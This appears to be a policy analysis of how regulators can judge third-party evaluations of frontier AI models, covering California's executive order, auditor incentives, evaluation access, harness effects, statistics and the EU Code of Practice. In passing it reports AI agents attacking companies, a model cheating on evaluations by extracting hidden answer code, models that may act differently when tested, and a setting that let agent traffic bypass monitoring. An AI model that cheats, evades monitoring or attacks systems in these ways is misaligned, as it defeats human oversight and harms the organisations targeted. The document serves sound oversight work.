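California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued Executive Order N-9-26 on 18 September 2026, after a series of attacks by AI agents on outside companies. The order required agencies to bring forward their work on both statutes and to consult experts on stronger laws. TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* lists the questions for the experts as whether to station IVOs inside frontier laboratories, whether to have outsiders verify the safety documents developers already file, how to create an emergency shutdown for models, and whether developers should report more kinds of loss-of-control incident. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that Newsom had vetoed a bill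 containing some of these measures two years earlier.

Published accounts conflict on the order's deadline for the auditor register. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026) gives 16 November 2026 for the recommendations, 1 May 2027 for the IVO criteria and 1 December 2027 for key work on the register. Mondaq gives the same first two dates but puts the register's deadline at 1 May in one paragraph and 1 December in another. The December date is more likely to be correct, because both accounts give it when they list the deadlines separately. The 1 May 2027 deadline for the IVO criteria is eight months earlier than SB 813 requires.

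Newsom released the recommendations on 18 November. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the four experts proposed that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing and verification throughout a model's training, development and deployment. This would end the voluntary approach of SB 813. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the panel also wants California to license IVOs and revoke the licences of any that lose their independence or technical competence. The panel wants the state to consider assigning evaluators to developers instead of letting developers hire them.

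Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories so that the laboratories keep working with them, CalMatters reports. An evaluator that takes no money from a developer still faces this pressure if the developer can refuse it access to the next model. The pressure is stronger for some organisations than for others. A member of the research group Redwood wrote, in the comments on *notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that losing official relationships with developers would be unwelcome but would not threaten the group's existence.

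The panel also suggested a surcharge on the fees developers pay to auditors to fund CalCompute, a planned public computing service. This would tax evaluation and, if developers still choose their evaluators, give them slightly more reason to prefer a cheap evaluation over a thorough and expensive one. A levy based on revenue would raise the same money without that effect.

The recommendations have no legal force. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December 2026, and Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, will probably sign or veto them.

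### What happened when regulators relied on credit ratings

American regulators have long relied on private assessors paid by the companies they assess. One example is the credit rating, an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. In 1936 bank regulators began using ratings to restrict which bonds banks could buy, and insurance regulators followed. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) started using the ratings of recognised agencies to decide how much capital brokers had to hold, and it later used ratings to limit what money market funds could buy. By the mid-1970s the agencies had largely switched from charging investors for ratings to charging issuers, the companies selling the debt.

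Because regulators relied on credit ratings, a triple-A rating allowed regulated funds to hold a bond, which made the rating valuable even when the issuer and the investor both doubted its accuracy. The legal scholar Frank Partnoy called this a "regulatory license". An issuer could also get preliminary opinions from several agencies and hire the most favourable one. Strict agencies therefore lost business, which was enough to inflate ratings without any bribery.

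The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created to investigate the 2008 crash, reported in 2011 that 83 percent of the mortgage securities Moody's had rated triple-A in 2006 were eventually downgraded. Payment by issuers contributed to these failures, but so did the rating agencies' models, which badly underestimated the chance that house prices would fall across the whole country at once. An agency paid by investors could have made the same mistake, but an issuer-paid agency with a better model would have had trouble selling its stricter ratings.

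In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress ordered federal agencies to remove references to credit ratings from their regulations and to substitute other standards of creditworthiness. Issuers continued to pay for ratings. Congress also told the SEC to study a system in which a public board would assign rating agencies to issuers of complex securities. The SEC delivered the study in December 2012 but did not set up the board.

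Removing the ratings meant that regulators needed something to replace them. Federal bank regulators told banks to judge for themselves whether a bond's issuer could pay. A regulator that stopped relying on outside evaluations of AI models would have the same problem unless it could test models itself.

SB 813's ban on result-based payment would not have prevented the inflated credit ratings, because an issuer could still pay a flat fee to the agency it expected to be lenient. The ban stops a developer from paying more for a pass, but the developer can still take its next model to a different evaluator.

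### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on what happens when a regulator changes who picks and pays the assessor comes from India. The state of Gujarat required many polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit by a private auditor they chose and paid. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment, run with the state's pollution regulator, on 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat.

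The researchers randomly selected about half of the factories for a new system, while the others continued to hire their own auditors. In the new system, the researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each factory and paid the auditor a flat fee from a central pool, so it gained nothing by pleasing the factory. Independent engineers conducted "back-checks", revisiting a random sample of the factories soon after the audit to measure the same pollutants at the same points. In the second year, an auditor's pay also depended on how closely its readings matched the back-check readings.

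Under the old system, auditors reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit. They reported only 7 percent of factories as over the limit for particulates, the fine dust in chimney smoke, but back-checks showed the true figure was 59 percent. Auditors in the new system were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading complied. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly where the new rules applied. This is strong evidence that incentives caused the false reports, because each firm had the same skills and equipment under both systems.

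Average factory emissions also fell under the new system, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much emissions normally vary between factories). The reductions came mainly from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from a regulator with accurate reports. Better auditing would have achieved much less if the regulator had ignored the results.

The experiment changed assignment, payment and checking together, so it can't show how much each contributed. A government that adopted only the central pool could not count on an 80 percent improvement.

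### A market with few evaluators and few developers

The central finding should apply to AI evaluations because it concerns ordinary commercial motives. An evaluator that needs a client's future business has a reason to decide close calls in the client's favour, whether it is measuring smoke or a model's hacking skill. Flat fees from a common pool are also easy to copy. Levi and colleagues report that Illinois may already charge large frontier developers a share of the cost of administering SB 315. A legislature could expand such a charge to cover the evaluations.

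Random assignment would do less for frontier AI than it did in Gujarat. Gujarat had many auditors, so an auditor who annoyed one factory lost little. Suppose that only three organisations are qualified to test frontier models, that a developer releases four models a year, and that the state picks an evaluator at random for each. A particular evaluator then has about an 80 percent chance, 1 − (2/3)⁴, of getting at least one of those jobs in a year, so the two are likely to meet again. The evaluator no longer has to win the contract, but it may still want help from the developer's engineers and may hope to work for the company one day. The three organisations may also have different specialities, in which case a random draw could assign a biology laboratory to test a model's hacking abilities.

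A small market also makes the threat to revoke an evaluator's licence less believable. If there were only three evaluators, revoking one licence would remove a third of the country's capacity, and developers with compulsory evaluations would have to wait for the other two. The FRONTIER Act provides for a possible shortage. The duty to retain an IVO would begin only a year after the first licensed IVO had capacity to take on a client, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report each year on the number, capacity and independence of IVOs.

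Back-checks are the most promising part to copy, and the bill includes a version of them in which the Under Secretary could order a further assessment at any time to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings. Rechecking a random sample of whole evaluations would be a poor deterrent in a small market. If an evaluator does five evaluations a year and the regulator rechecks each with a probability of 20 percent, there is a 33 percent chance that it rechecks none of them that year.

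The regulator could instead recheck part of every evaluation. In the hypothetical test with 40 hacking tasks, suppose the laboratory recorded ten successful break-ins as failures. A regulator that reran eight tasks chosen at random would have about a 92 percent chance of including at least one of the ten. Models don't behave identically on every run, so one discrepancy would justify questions but not prove dishonesty. The regulator would also need access to the same version of the model and enough skilled staff to run the tasks.

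The main difference from Gujarat is that a back-check can prove less about an AI evaluation. The limit for particulates in Gujarat was a number, so a second engineer with a working instrument could establish whether a chimney exceeded it. Rerunning an AI evaluation can also catch a false report, but it cannot show that the test measured the wrong thing. The Gujarat reforms would therefore make evaluators more honest but would not improve their tests.

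### What a developer can buy besides a favourable report

Fees can also distort results even when the evaluator reports every score truthfully. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) explored this in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* with a simulation of six AI developers, an evaluator that publishes benchmark scores, a regulator, funders, the media and 51 groups of customers. It runs for 40 rounds, each representing about a month. In one version, the developers, funders and regulator follow simple rules, and in another, language models play those parts.

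To study evaluator capture, an evaluator's loss of independence from the companies that fund it, the researchers made the evaluator a business. Developers could pay to submit several versions of a model in each round and keep the best score. Those that paid also received early information about how new benchmarks would be scored. Richer developers had extra money to spend on submissions.

Repeated attempts can raise a model's best score by chance, even if the model hasn't improved. If the measured score varies randomly around the model's true level μ with standard deviation σ, the paper approximates the expected best of N attempts as μ + σ√(2 ln N). For ten attempts, this is 2.1σ above the true level. The approximation is too high for small N, and the exact figure for ten normally distributed scores is about 1.5σ. As an example of repeated attempts, Dave and colleagues cite Meta's private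 testing of 27 variants on the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena before it released Llama 4.

The simulated effects were small and uncertain. In two runs with language models, the gap between published scores and what customers got from the models widened by 0.011 and 0.008 compared with matched runs without the paid services. On average, the share of their budgets that developers spent on safety fell by about one percentage point. Market concentration fell in those two runs but rose in the 30 rule-based runs, and the researchers regard neither change as established. They also chose many of the important numbers themselves, including how much early information a payment buys, and they removed the usual delay before scores appear, which exaggerates the effect. They present the simulation as a source of hypotheses, not predictions about real markets.

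It is also a simulation of leaderboards that customers read. The evaluator never decides whether a model is safe, and the regulator attaches no legal protection to a score. The two runs therefore provide almost no evidence about how large the bias would be under a law like SB 813.

The mechanism is still a useful warning for anyone drafting such a law, because the payment rules in SB 813 and the FRONTIER Act's audit clause would not prevent it. A developer could pay the market rate for each of ten evaluations, whatever the results, and show the regulator only the best one. Paying evaluators from a central pool would not prevent this either if developers could request unlimited attempts. The regulator would need to receive every result. The FRONTIER Act partly achieves this by requiring an IVO to send each assessment report to the Under Secretary and the developer simultaneously, but a developer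 could still pay a different organisation for private practice runs first.

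## Whether an evaluation supports the claim made from it

An honest evaluator with no stake in the result can still claim more than its tests support. A regulator should therefore ask, in this order, what exactly the evaluator claims, which version of the model it tested, what access and time it had, how hard it tried to bring out the model's abilities, how it scored the results, how uncertain those results are, and who could edit the report. This order saves work because a regulator who finds that the evaluator tested the wrong model doesn't need to check the statistics.

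In the hypothetical case, the model solved 4 of 40 hacking tasks, and the laboratory concluded that the model cannot break into a company's network without expert human help.

### What exactly the evaluator claims

The laboratory's conclusion is hard to check because it doesn't specify the kind of network, what counts as expert help, or how many attempts the attacker gets. A regulator therefore cannot tell what result would have proved it wrong. In the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), nine countries and the EU recommend settling such details before testing. Evaluators should define precisely what they are measuring, list what they leave out, and measure separate components separately. For a break-in, that could mean separate scores for finding a weakness, exploiting it, and moving through the network undetected. The guidance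 does not cover tests of agents or the interpretation of results, so a regulator still has to judge whether a score supports a conclusion.

METR made a much more usable claim about OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It judged the model a low-risk, incremental improvement with respect to the automation of AI research and "rogue replication", in which a model copies itself and runs outside human control. METR also estimated the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time, at 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350. A regulator could use METR's claim about risk in a decision about either threat, but not in one about biological weapons.

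A sound test can be used to support a claim about something it did not measure. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) recommends that reviewers check whether "capture the flag" exercises measure the ability to carry out real attacks or only the ability to solve puzzles, and whether questions about pathogens measure the ability to make a weapon or only knowledge of microbiology.

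### Which version it tested

A developer may keep changing a model while outsiders test it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that long evaluations make this worse, because over 20 business days the model can change so much that the tested version no longer resembles the released one.

The product can also change while the model stays the same. Brundage and colleagues call this "configuration drift". For example, relaxing a filter or changing the model's standing instructions could make misuse easier. The evaluation report should identify the exact checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from one point in its training) and the tools, filters and instructions tested with it. If it gives only the product's name, the regulator can't know whether the findings apply to what the public will use.

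Which version of a model an evaluator should test also depends on the claim. For its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received both the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version. An evaluator needs the version without safeguards to measure what the model can do, and the version customers will get to find out whether the safeguards work. A laboratory that tested only the public version and reported that the model "could not" write an attack might have mistaken a refusal for an inability.

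### What access and time the evaluator had

Developers largely control the terms of outside evaluations. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), developers have limited evaluators' access to details of their models and demanded results quickly. For example, the UK's AISI and the evaluation group Apollo Research had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

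The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers sign voluntarily, calls for "appropriate" access and suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels to define "appropriate" more precisely. The levels are their interpretation and do not appear in the Code. The last column of the table lists the claims a clean result would reasonably support at each level.

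| Access level | What the evaluator receives | What a clean result supports |
|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Can query the model, read its written reasoning, use versions without refusals and switch filters off; gets basic information about training and safeguards; at least 20 business days | The model has no dangerous ability that is easy to find |
| AL2, "grey-box" | Can also train the model on the evaluator's own data and see the probabilities it gives to possible outputs; gets a description of the developer's test methods; at least 20 business days | Targeted efforts to bring out a hidden ability failed too |
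| AL3, "white-box" | Can also inspect and alter the model's internal computations; gets full internal test reports; more than 20 business days | The best available evidence that the ability is absent, though still not proof |

Deeper access lets an evaluator run more tests and different kinds of tests. An evaluator with AL1 access can estimate how often a model gives a dangerous answer only by asking many times, while one with AL2 access can read the probabilities directly and get a more precise estimate from fewer samples. Extra training can bring out abilities that no prompt would reveal. But one kind of access doesn't make up for the lack of another. For example, an evaluator with one week has no time to use a thousand pages of documents.

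Charnock and colleagues' proposal is unclear about how much time AL1 gives evaluators. It describes AL1 as leaving too little time to rerun tests or design new ones, yet sets the same 20-day minimum for AL1 as for AL2. Still, the hypothetical laboratory's two weeks are only ten business days, which is less than the minimum for even the lowest level.

One proposal is to give evaluators access level AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for significant jumps in ability, and AL3, which includes white-box access, for much larger jumps or when a decision to release the model depends on the result. A law that protects a developer for passing an evaluation makes the result about as important as it is in a release decision, so by this reasoning the law should require AL3. But in January 2026 no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box access on a closed model. Legislators who want to offer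 strong protection would therefore be asking for evidence that evaluators had little experience of producing.

Evaluators can check some claims only with access to the company as well as the model. For example, testing a model remotely reveals little about a developer's claim that its monitoring would catch one of its own AI agents misbehaving inside the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving evaluators access similar to an employee's, usually in the developer's offices. In the first such assessment, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring system. METR found that changing a single setting relabelled an agent's traffic, which then bypassed the monitoring entirely.

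Working on site does not guarantee that evaluators get the access they need. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating its agents' attack on the AI company Hugging Face, but they could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data.

### How hard it tried, and why one model got two scores

A model's score also depends on its harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, contains an extreme example. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games whose rules and goals players must work out for themselves. The score compares how efficiently a model plays with how efficiently people do. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in one harness and 99.9 percent in another, on the same day and the same semi-private set of games.

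ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can build on earlier work.

The two scores also come from different reasoning effort settings, "max" for the Standard score and "high" for the Provider Adapter score. At "max", Astra scored 62.7 percent in the Standard harness and 98.6 percent in the Provider Adapter harness, so changing the harness alone added about 36 points. At "high", the change added 45 points. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7 percent in the Provider Adapter harness, well above its best Standard result. The 99.9 percent run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared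 with $26,000, so a regulator cannot judge how well an evaluator elicited a model's abilities by how much the evaluator spent.

OpenAI had found a similar effect two months earlier. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. The official harness had been discarding the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest part of long conversations. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's results for Astra support its explanation.

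Astra's two scores are useful for different purposes. The Standard harness is better for comparing companies' models under equal conditions, while the Provider Adapter harness is closer to what a model can do with good tools. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that many people, including TNW in its own earlier coverage, mistakenly compared Astra's Provider Adapter score of 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's Standard score of 7.8 percent. Astra's Standard score, the one comparable with Sol's, was 62.7 percent.

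Suppose a law required extra safeguards for any model that scored above 70 percent on some test of dangerous ability. With a difference as large as Astra's, the same model would score above or below the threshold depending on the harness. For a claim about danger, the regulator should generally use the higher score, because a determined attacker will look for the better harness. ARC-AGI-3 does not measure danger, and remembering earlier moves may matter more in its games than in other tests, so the effect may not be as large for hacking. But a break-in also takes many steps, so the laboratory should have checked whether the harness makes a similar difference there.

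A good report describes several harnesses and prompts and shows that further effort had stopped improving the score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends recording each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. Such a record also protects against evaluators overstating the model's ability by tuning their prompts too closely to the test questions. The clearest sign of an inadequate report is a low score from one default setup with no account of what else the evaluator tried.

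### How it scored the results

In METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended almost entirely on how METR scored cheating. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its usual harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Counting cheating attempts as failures, which is METR's normal practice, gave a 50% time horizon of about 11 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a 95% range from 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work).

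METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. METR disclosed this, but a regulator that accepted METR's conclusion would still be relying partly on OpenAI's own data.

Whether cheating should count as failure depends on the claim being tested. A model that steals the answers has not shown that it can do the work. But if the claim is that a model cannot break into computers, its breaking into the test's scoring software is evidence against that claim. The evaluator should report attempts to cheat separately, since a single score would hide them.

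Automatic scoring can introduce errors, especially when another AI model does the grading. An evaluator should check a representative sample of the grades against human judgement. If the report gives only a final percentage, without the scoring rule or a list of excluded attempts, the regulator cannot tell how much the result would change under another reasonable rule.

### What 300 clean trials establish

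The model succeeded on 4 of 40 tasks, or 10 percent, but 40 is a small sample. If the tasks were randomly selected from a larger set, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the model's success rate on the whole set would run from about 4 to 23 percent.

Suppose the laboratory also let the model attempt a complete break-in of a simulated office network 300 times, and it never succeeded. If the attempts are independent and each has a true probability *p* of success, the probability of 300 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives a 95 percent upper bound of 0.99 percent. A convenient approximation is 3 divided by the number of trials, which here gives 1 percent.

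If the true rate of successful attacks were above 1 percent, 300 trials with no successes would happen less than 5 percent of the time. Such a result doesn't establish that the rate is zero. An attacker who can make 100 independent attempts, each with a 1 percent chance, has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. So even a perfect result in this test would not support a claim that attacks cannot succeed. Lowering the 1 percent bound to 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 trials with no successes.

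The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- **The trials are independent.** If the laboratory ran 30 scenarios ten times each, and the model always did the same thing in a given scenario, it really had 30 trials. The bound is then about 10 percent.
- **The scoring catches every success.** If the scorer notices only half of them, the bound doubles to about 2 percent.
- **The trials resemble real use.** Three hundred attempts on one simulated office network provide no statistical bound for a hospital or a factory, or for an attacker with better tools.
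- **The model behaves the same way in the test as in real use.** This assumption fails if the model recognises that it is being tested and acts differently.

Running more trials does not help if either of the last two assumptions fails. A million attempts on an unrealistic network would give a very precise estimate of how the model performs on that network, but not of how it would perform on a realistic one. A regulator should therefore be suspicious of a report that gives a tight statistical bound without explaining why the trials resemble the situation the regulator is worried about.

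### Why finding nothing is weaker evidence

Other experts can examine the record of a successful break-in and repeat the attack. A failed attempt is harder to interpret, because the cause may be a poor prompt, too little computing time or the wrong tools, and the evaluator can never try every alternative.

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a model has a dangerous ability. The evaluator's test detects the ability in 60 percent of the models that have it, and wrongly reports it in 2 percent of those that don't. If the test detects the ability, the probability that the model has it rises to about 97 percent. If the test doesn't detect it, the probability falls only to 29 percent. If much better elicitation raised the detection rate from 60 to 95 percent, a negative result would lower the probability to about 5 percent.

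Nobody knows the equivalent of the 60 percent figure for a real test. An evaluator can estimate it by checking whether its methods find abilities that other people have already demonstrated, but this works less well for a new model with new abilities. In their paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues cite an Anthropic test model that showed a strong tendency to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's automated evaluations had not detected severe misalignment in it. That case concerns how a model tends to behave more than what it can do, but it also shows that an evaluation that finds no problem may have missed one.

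Positive findings can also be wrong. METR had trouble evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol because apparent successes might not have been real. But a regulator can settle most doubts about a success by examining it, while a doubtful failure calls for another evaluation. Regulators can therefore reasonably act on one well-documented dangerous result but ask for much more evidence before accepting a finding of no danger.

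### Who could edit the report

An evaluator can lose its independence when the developer reviews its draft. METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve its post on GPT-5.6 Sol. According to METR, the review was informally understood to be about confidential information and did not change METR's conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

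A developer has good reasons to see a draft, since it can correct factual errors and remove details that would help attackers or competitors. For embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues propose giving the developer a narrow right to redact sensitive information. The evaluator would control everything else and tell readers whether any redaction affects the conclusions. Brundage and colleagues would also record the developer's objections and the auditor's response.

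The regulator should ask for the developer's contract with the evaluator as well as the report. If the contract lets the developer block unfavourable conclusions, a favourable report is weak evidence even if the developer never used that power, because the regulator may be seeing only the reports the developer was willing to release. The FRONTIER Act's requirement that IVOs send their reports to the regulator and the developer at the same time would reduce this problem.

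### How much assurance the whole exercise gives

Brundage and colleagues combine access, time and independence in four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Each AAL describes how much confidence a reader can have in an audit's conclusions, including those about the whole company, whereas an access level describes what the evaluator received.

| Level | Typical work | Example of a supported conclusion | What the auditors could miss |
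|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months, mainly testing one system remotely | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months, with some access to the model's internals, company documents and staff | Auditors reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems in areas they did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
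| AAL-3, high | Several years, with access to all models and decisions | The company conducted no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous verification, including hardware checks and surprise inspections | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Evasion methods that nobody has anticipated |

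At AAL-1, auditors largely take the developer's statements at face value, so a court that relied on an AAL-1 audit to presume reasonable care would be relying heavily on the developer's own word. At AAL-2, auditors check that the model they examined is the one the developer has deployed, and they can often detect sloppy practices or selective reporting of good results.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They estimate, with great uncertainty, that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and AAL-2 $1 million or more, while the higher levels could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon. If a law required AAL-3 or AAL-4 today, auditors may not yet know how to provide it.

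### A decision on the hypothetical report

Suppose the regulator asks its questions and learns the following. The laboratory tested a checkpoint from three weeks before release, and the developer has since given the model web search. The laboratory worked remotely for ten business days with a version that did not refuse requests. It used only its default harness, scored the attempts automatically, and checked a sample by hand. All 300 attempts at a complete break-in used copies of the same simulated office network. The developer could remove trade secrets from the report but could not change its conclusions.

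The regulator should not accept the claim that the model cannot break into a company's network without expert help, because too little of the work supports it. Even to accept a more cautious claim, such as that the model rarely succeeds against ordinary office networks, the regulator would need tests of the release version on several realistic networks and evidence that better harnesses made no difference.

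A regulator can accept the narrower claim that the checkpoint, run in the laboratory's harness without web search, completed no break-ins in 300 attempts on one simulated network. That claim is useful for deciding what to test next, but it is a poor basis for protecting the developer from lawsuits.

If the regulator has to decide about the release itself, it should ask for more evidence. The most valuable addition would be a rerun on the release version, with web search and the harness the developer uses for its own best agents. Next, the laboratory should try different networks, since another 300 attempts on the same one would add little. The regulator should also ask for the failed attempts that came closest to success, because a model that repeatedly stops one step short may need only a small improvement to succeed.

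A regulator should reject an evaluation report as evidence about the release version if the developer has changed the model substantially and will not allow the evaluation to be rerun. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate justification, and a regulator could do the same.

On these facts, the regulator should accept the narrower claim and ask for the rerun before relying on the report for the release. If the rerun produces one genuine break-in without expert help, the regulator can reject the laboratory's original claim without waiting for the remaining tests.

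## Accepting compliance with a recognised standard or another government's rules

A regulator that questioned every evaluation report in this much detail would work slowly. It can instead approve a rulebook once and treat any developer who follows it as complying with the law. In the European Union, the rulebook is a technical standard or a code of practice. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a clause that accepts compliance with certain federal rules. In each case, the regulator decides to trust the rulebook before it has seen the model, so anything the rulebook fails to check goes unchecked for every developer who uses it.

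### The presumption of conformity in the EU AI Act

Article 40 of the EU AI Act gives legal effect to harmonised standards, technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that a model conforming to the standard meets the Act's requirements, but only "to the extent that those standards cover" them. A standard on testing models for hacking ability would therefore create no presumption about biological weapons. A well-known international standard creates no presumption unless it goes through the EU's own process.

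For general-purpose models, which include frontier models, the presumption does not depend on an outside evaluator. A developer could itself apply the standard and keep the records. The EU is deferring to the standard's method, and the Commission would still have to check whether the developer followed it properly.

A standard could cover the duties in Article 55(1), which requires developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", the most capable ones, to evaluate them using state-of-the-art protocols, including adversarial testing. Developers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. When these duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, no harmonised standard for general-purpose models existed. The standards bodies were still working on standards for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Frontier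 developers cannot claim the presumption until the Commission publishes a reference to a standard for general-purpose models.

Until a harmonised standard is available, Articles 53(4) and 55(2) allow a developer to "rely on" a code of practice to demonstrate compliance. Following a code is a recognised way to do this, but it does not create a presumption of compliance as following a standard does, so the Commission can still disagree. A developer that uses neither must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". Staying out of the code is therefore legal, but the developer has more to explain. Meta declined to sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025, and xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security.

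### What signing the Code of Practice proves

A signature proves that the developer has made a commitment, but not that the developer has kept it, that anyone outside the company has tested a particular model, or that the model is safe. According to the Code's statement of objectives, even adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act.

Signing still has practical benefits. The Commission has said that it will supervise signatories mainly by monitoring whether they follow the Code, so they have a much clearer idea of what officials will ask for. Under Article 101, the Commission must also take commitments made in a code into account when it sets a fine. That could reduce the fine for a signatory that tried to comply and failed, but it could also count against one that ignored its commitments.

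A court or regulator elsewhere should therefore give almost no weight to the mere fact that a developer signed the Code. The documents the developer produced under the Code are much better evidence, particularly the report on each model that it sends to the Commission's AI Office.

The Code's safety and security chapter requires signatories to have independent outside evaluators test a model for each systemic risk, in addition to the developer's own tests. These evaluators need expertise in the risk and adequate information security. After release, signatories must also give outside evaluators free access to the model for further testing.

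The Code is vaguer about how much access evaluators should get. Charnock and colleagues point out that "appropriate" access may mean best practice, the state of the art or "other more innovative processes", and that the Code does not specify when each is necessary. Two developers could therefore both claim to follow the Code even if one gave its evaluators far less access. A foreign regulator that accepted an evaluation only because it was done under the EU Code would not know how much access the evaluators had.

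### When the Code lets a developer do without an outside evaluator

A developer may skip the outside evaluation if it starts looking for a qualified evaluator early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and still can't find one. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risk is acceptable.

This exception is reasonable for a small market, since three busy laboratories could otherwise hold up every release in Europe. But the developer judges its own search for an evaluator and then decides how much the missing evaluation matters. A strict developer might delay the release or add safeguards, while a lax one could add a paragraph to its report and release the model anyway. The Commission should ask which evaluators the developer approached, what terms it offered them and why they refused, because an evaluator that turned down a week's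 work on a heavily restricted version of the model was not really unavailable.

The Code also excuses a developer from outside evaluation if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with respect to the risk in question. The reference is typically a model that has already gone through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result, and the developer must know enough about it to make a fair comparison. The developer then has to show that:

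- it foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm;
- the new model scores no higher than the reference on suitable lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences;
- no known difference in design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards is likely to raise the risk.

The exemption applies risk by risk. A model could qualify for biological weapons and still need an outside evaluation of its hacking ability.

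Comparing a model with a previously evaluated reference model makes sense for minor updates, because repeating a month of testing after every small change would occupy evaluators who could be examining new models. The lightweight benchmark is the weak point because changing the harness can move a model's score by tens of percentage points, as GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 showed. Two models with equal scores in a basic harness may therefore differ greatly in a better one. If evaluators missed a dangerous ability in the reference model, the comparison also carries that mistake forward, because a successor with the same ability appears unchanged.

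### The Commission's power to test the model itself

Article 92 allows the Commission to stop deferring and have its AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model. The office may do this to check whether the developer complies with the Act, if the information it has already requested is insufficient. It may also do so to investigate systemic risks, in particular after a qualified alert from the scientific panel that advises it. In either case, it must first consult the board of member states' representatives.

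The Commission may appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and may demand access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means. It can fine a developer that refuses. If the evaluation reveals a serious problem, Article 93 lets the Commission require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

These powers make the EU's deference easier to defend, because the Commission can still run its own evaluation when a provider has signed the code of practice or follows a harmonised standard. In practice, though, an evaluation to check compliance normally follows a request for documents, which takes time, and the Commission needs people who can run the tests. The Act also doesn't require Commission approval before release, so the model may already be in use when the evaluation starts.

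Under the Act, the Commission could fine developers of general-purpose models only from 2 August 2026, a year after their duties began, so during that year the main pressure on signatories to comply came from their own promise. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

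### Federal rules in place of state rules

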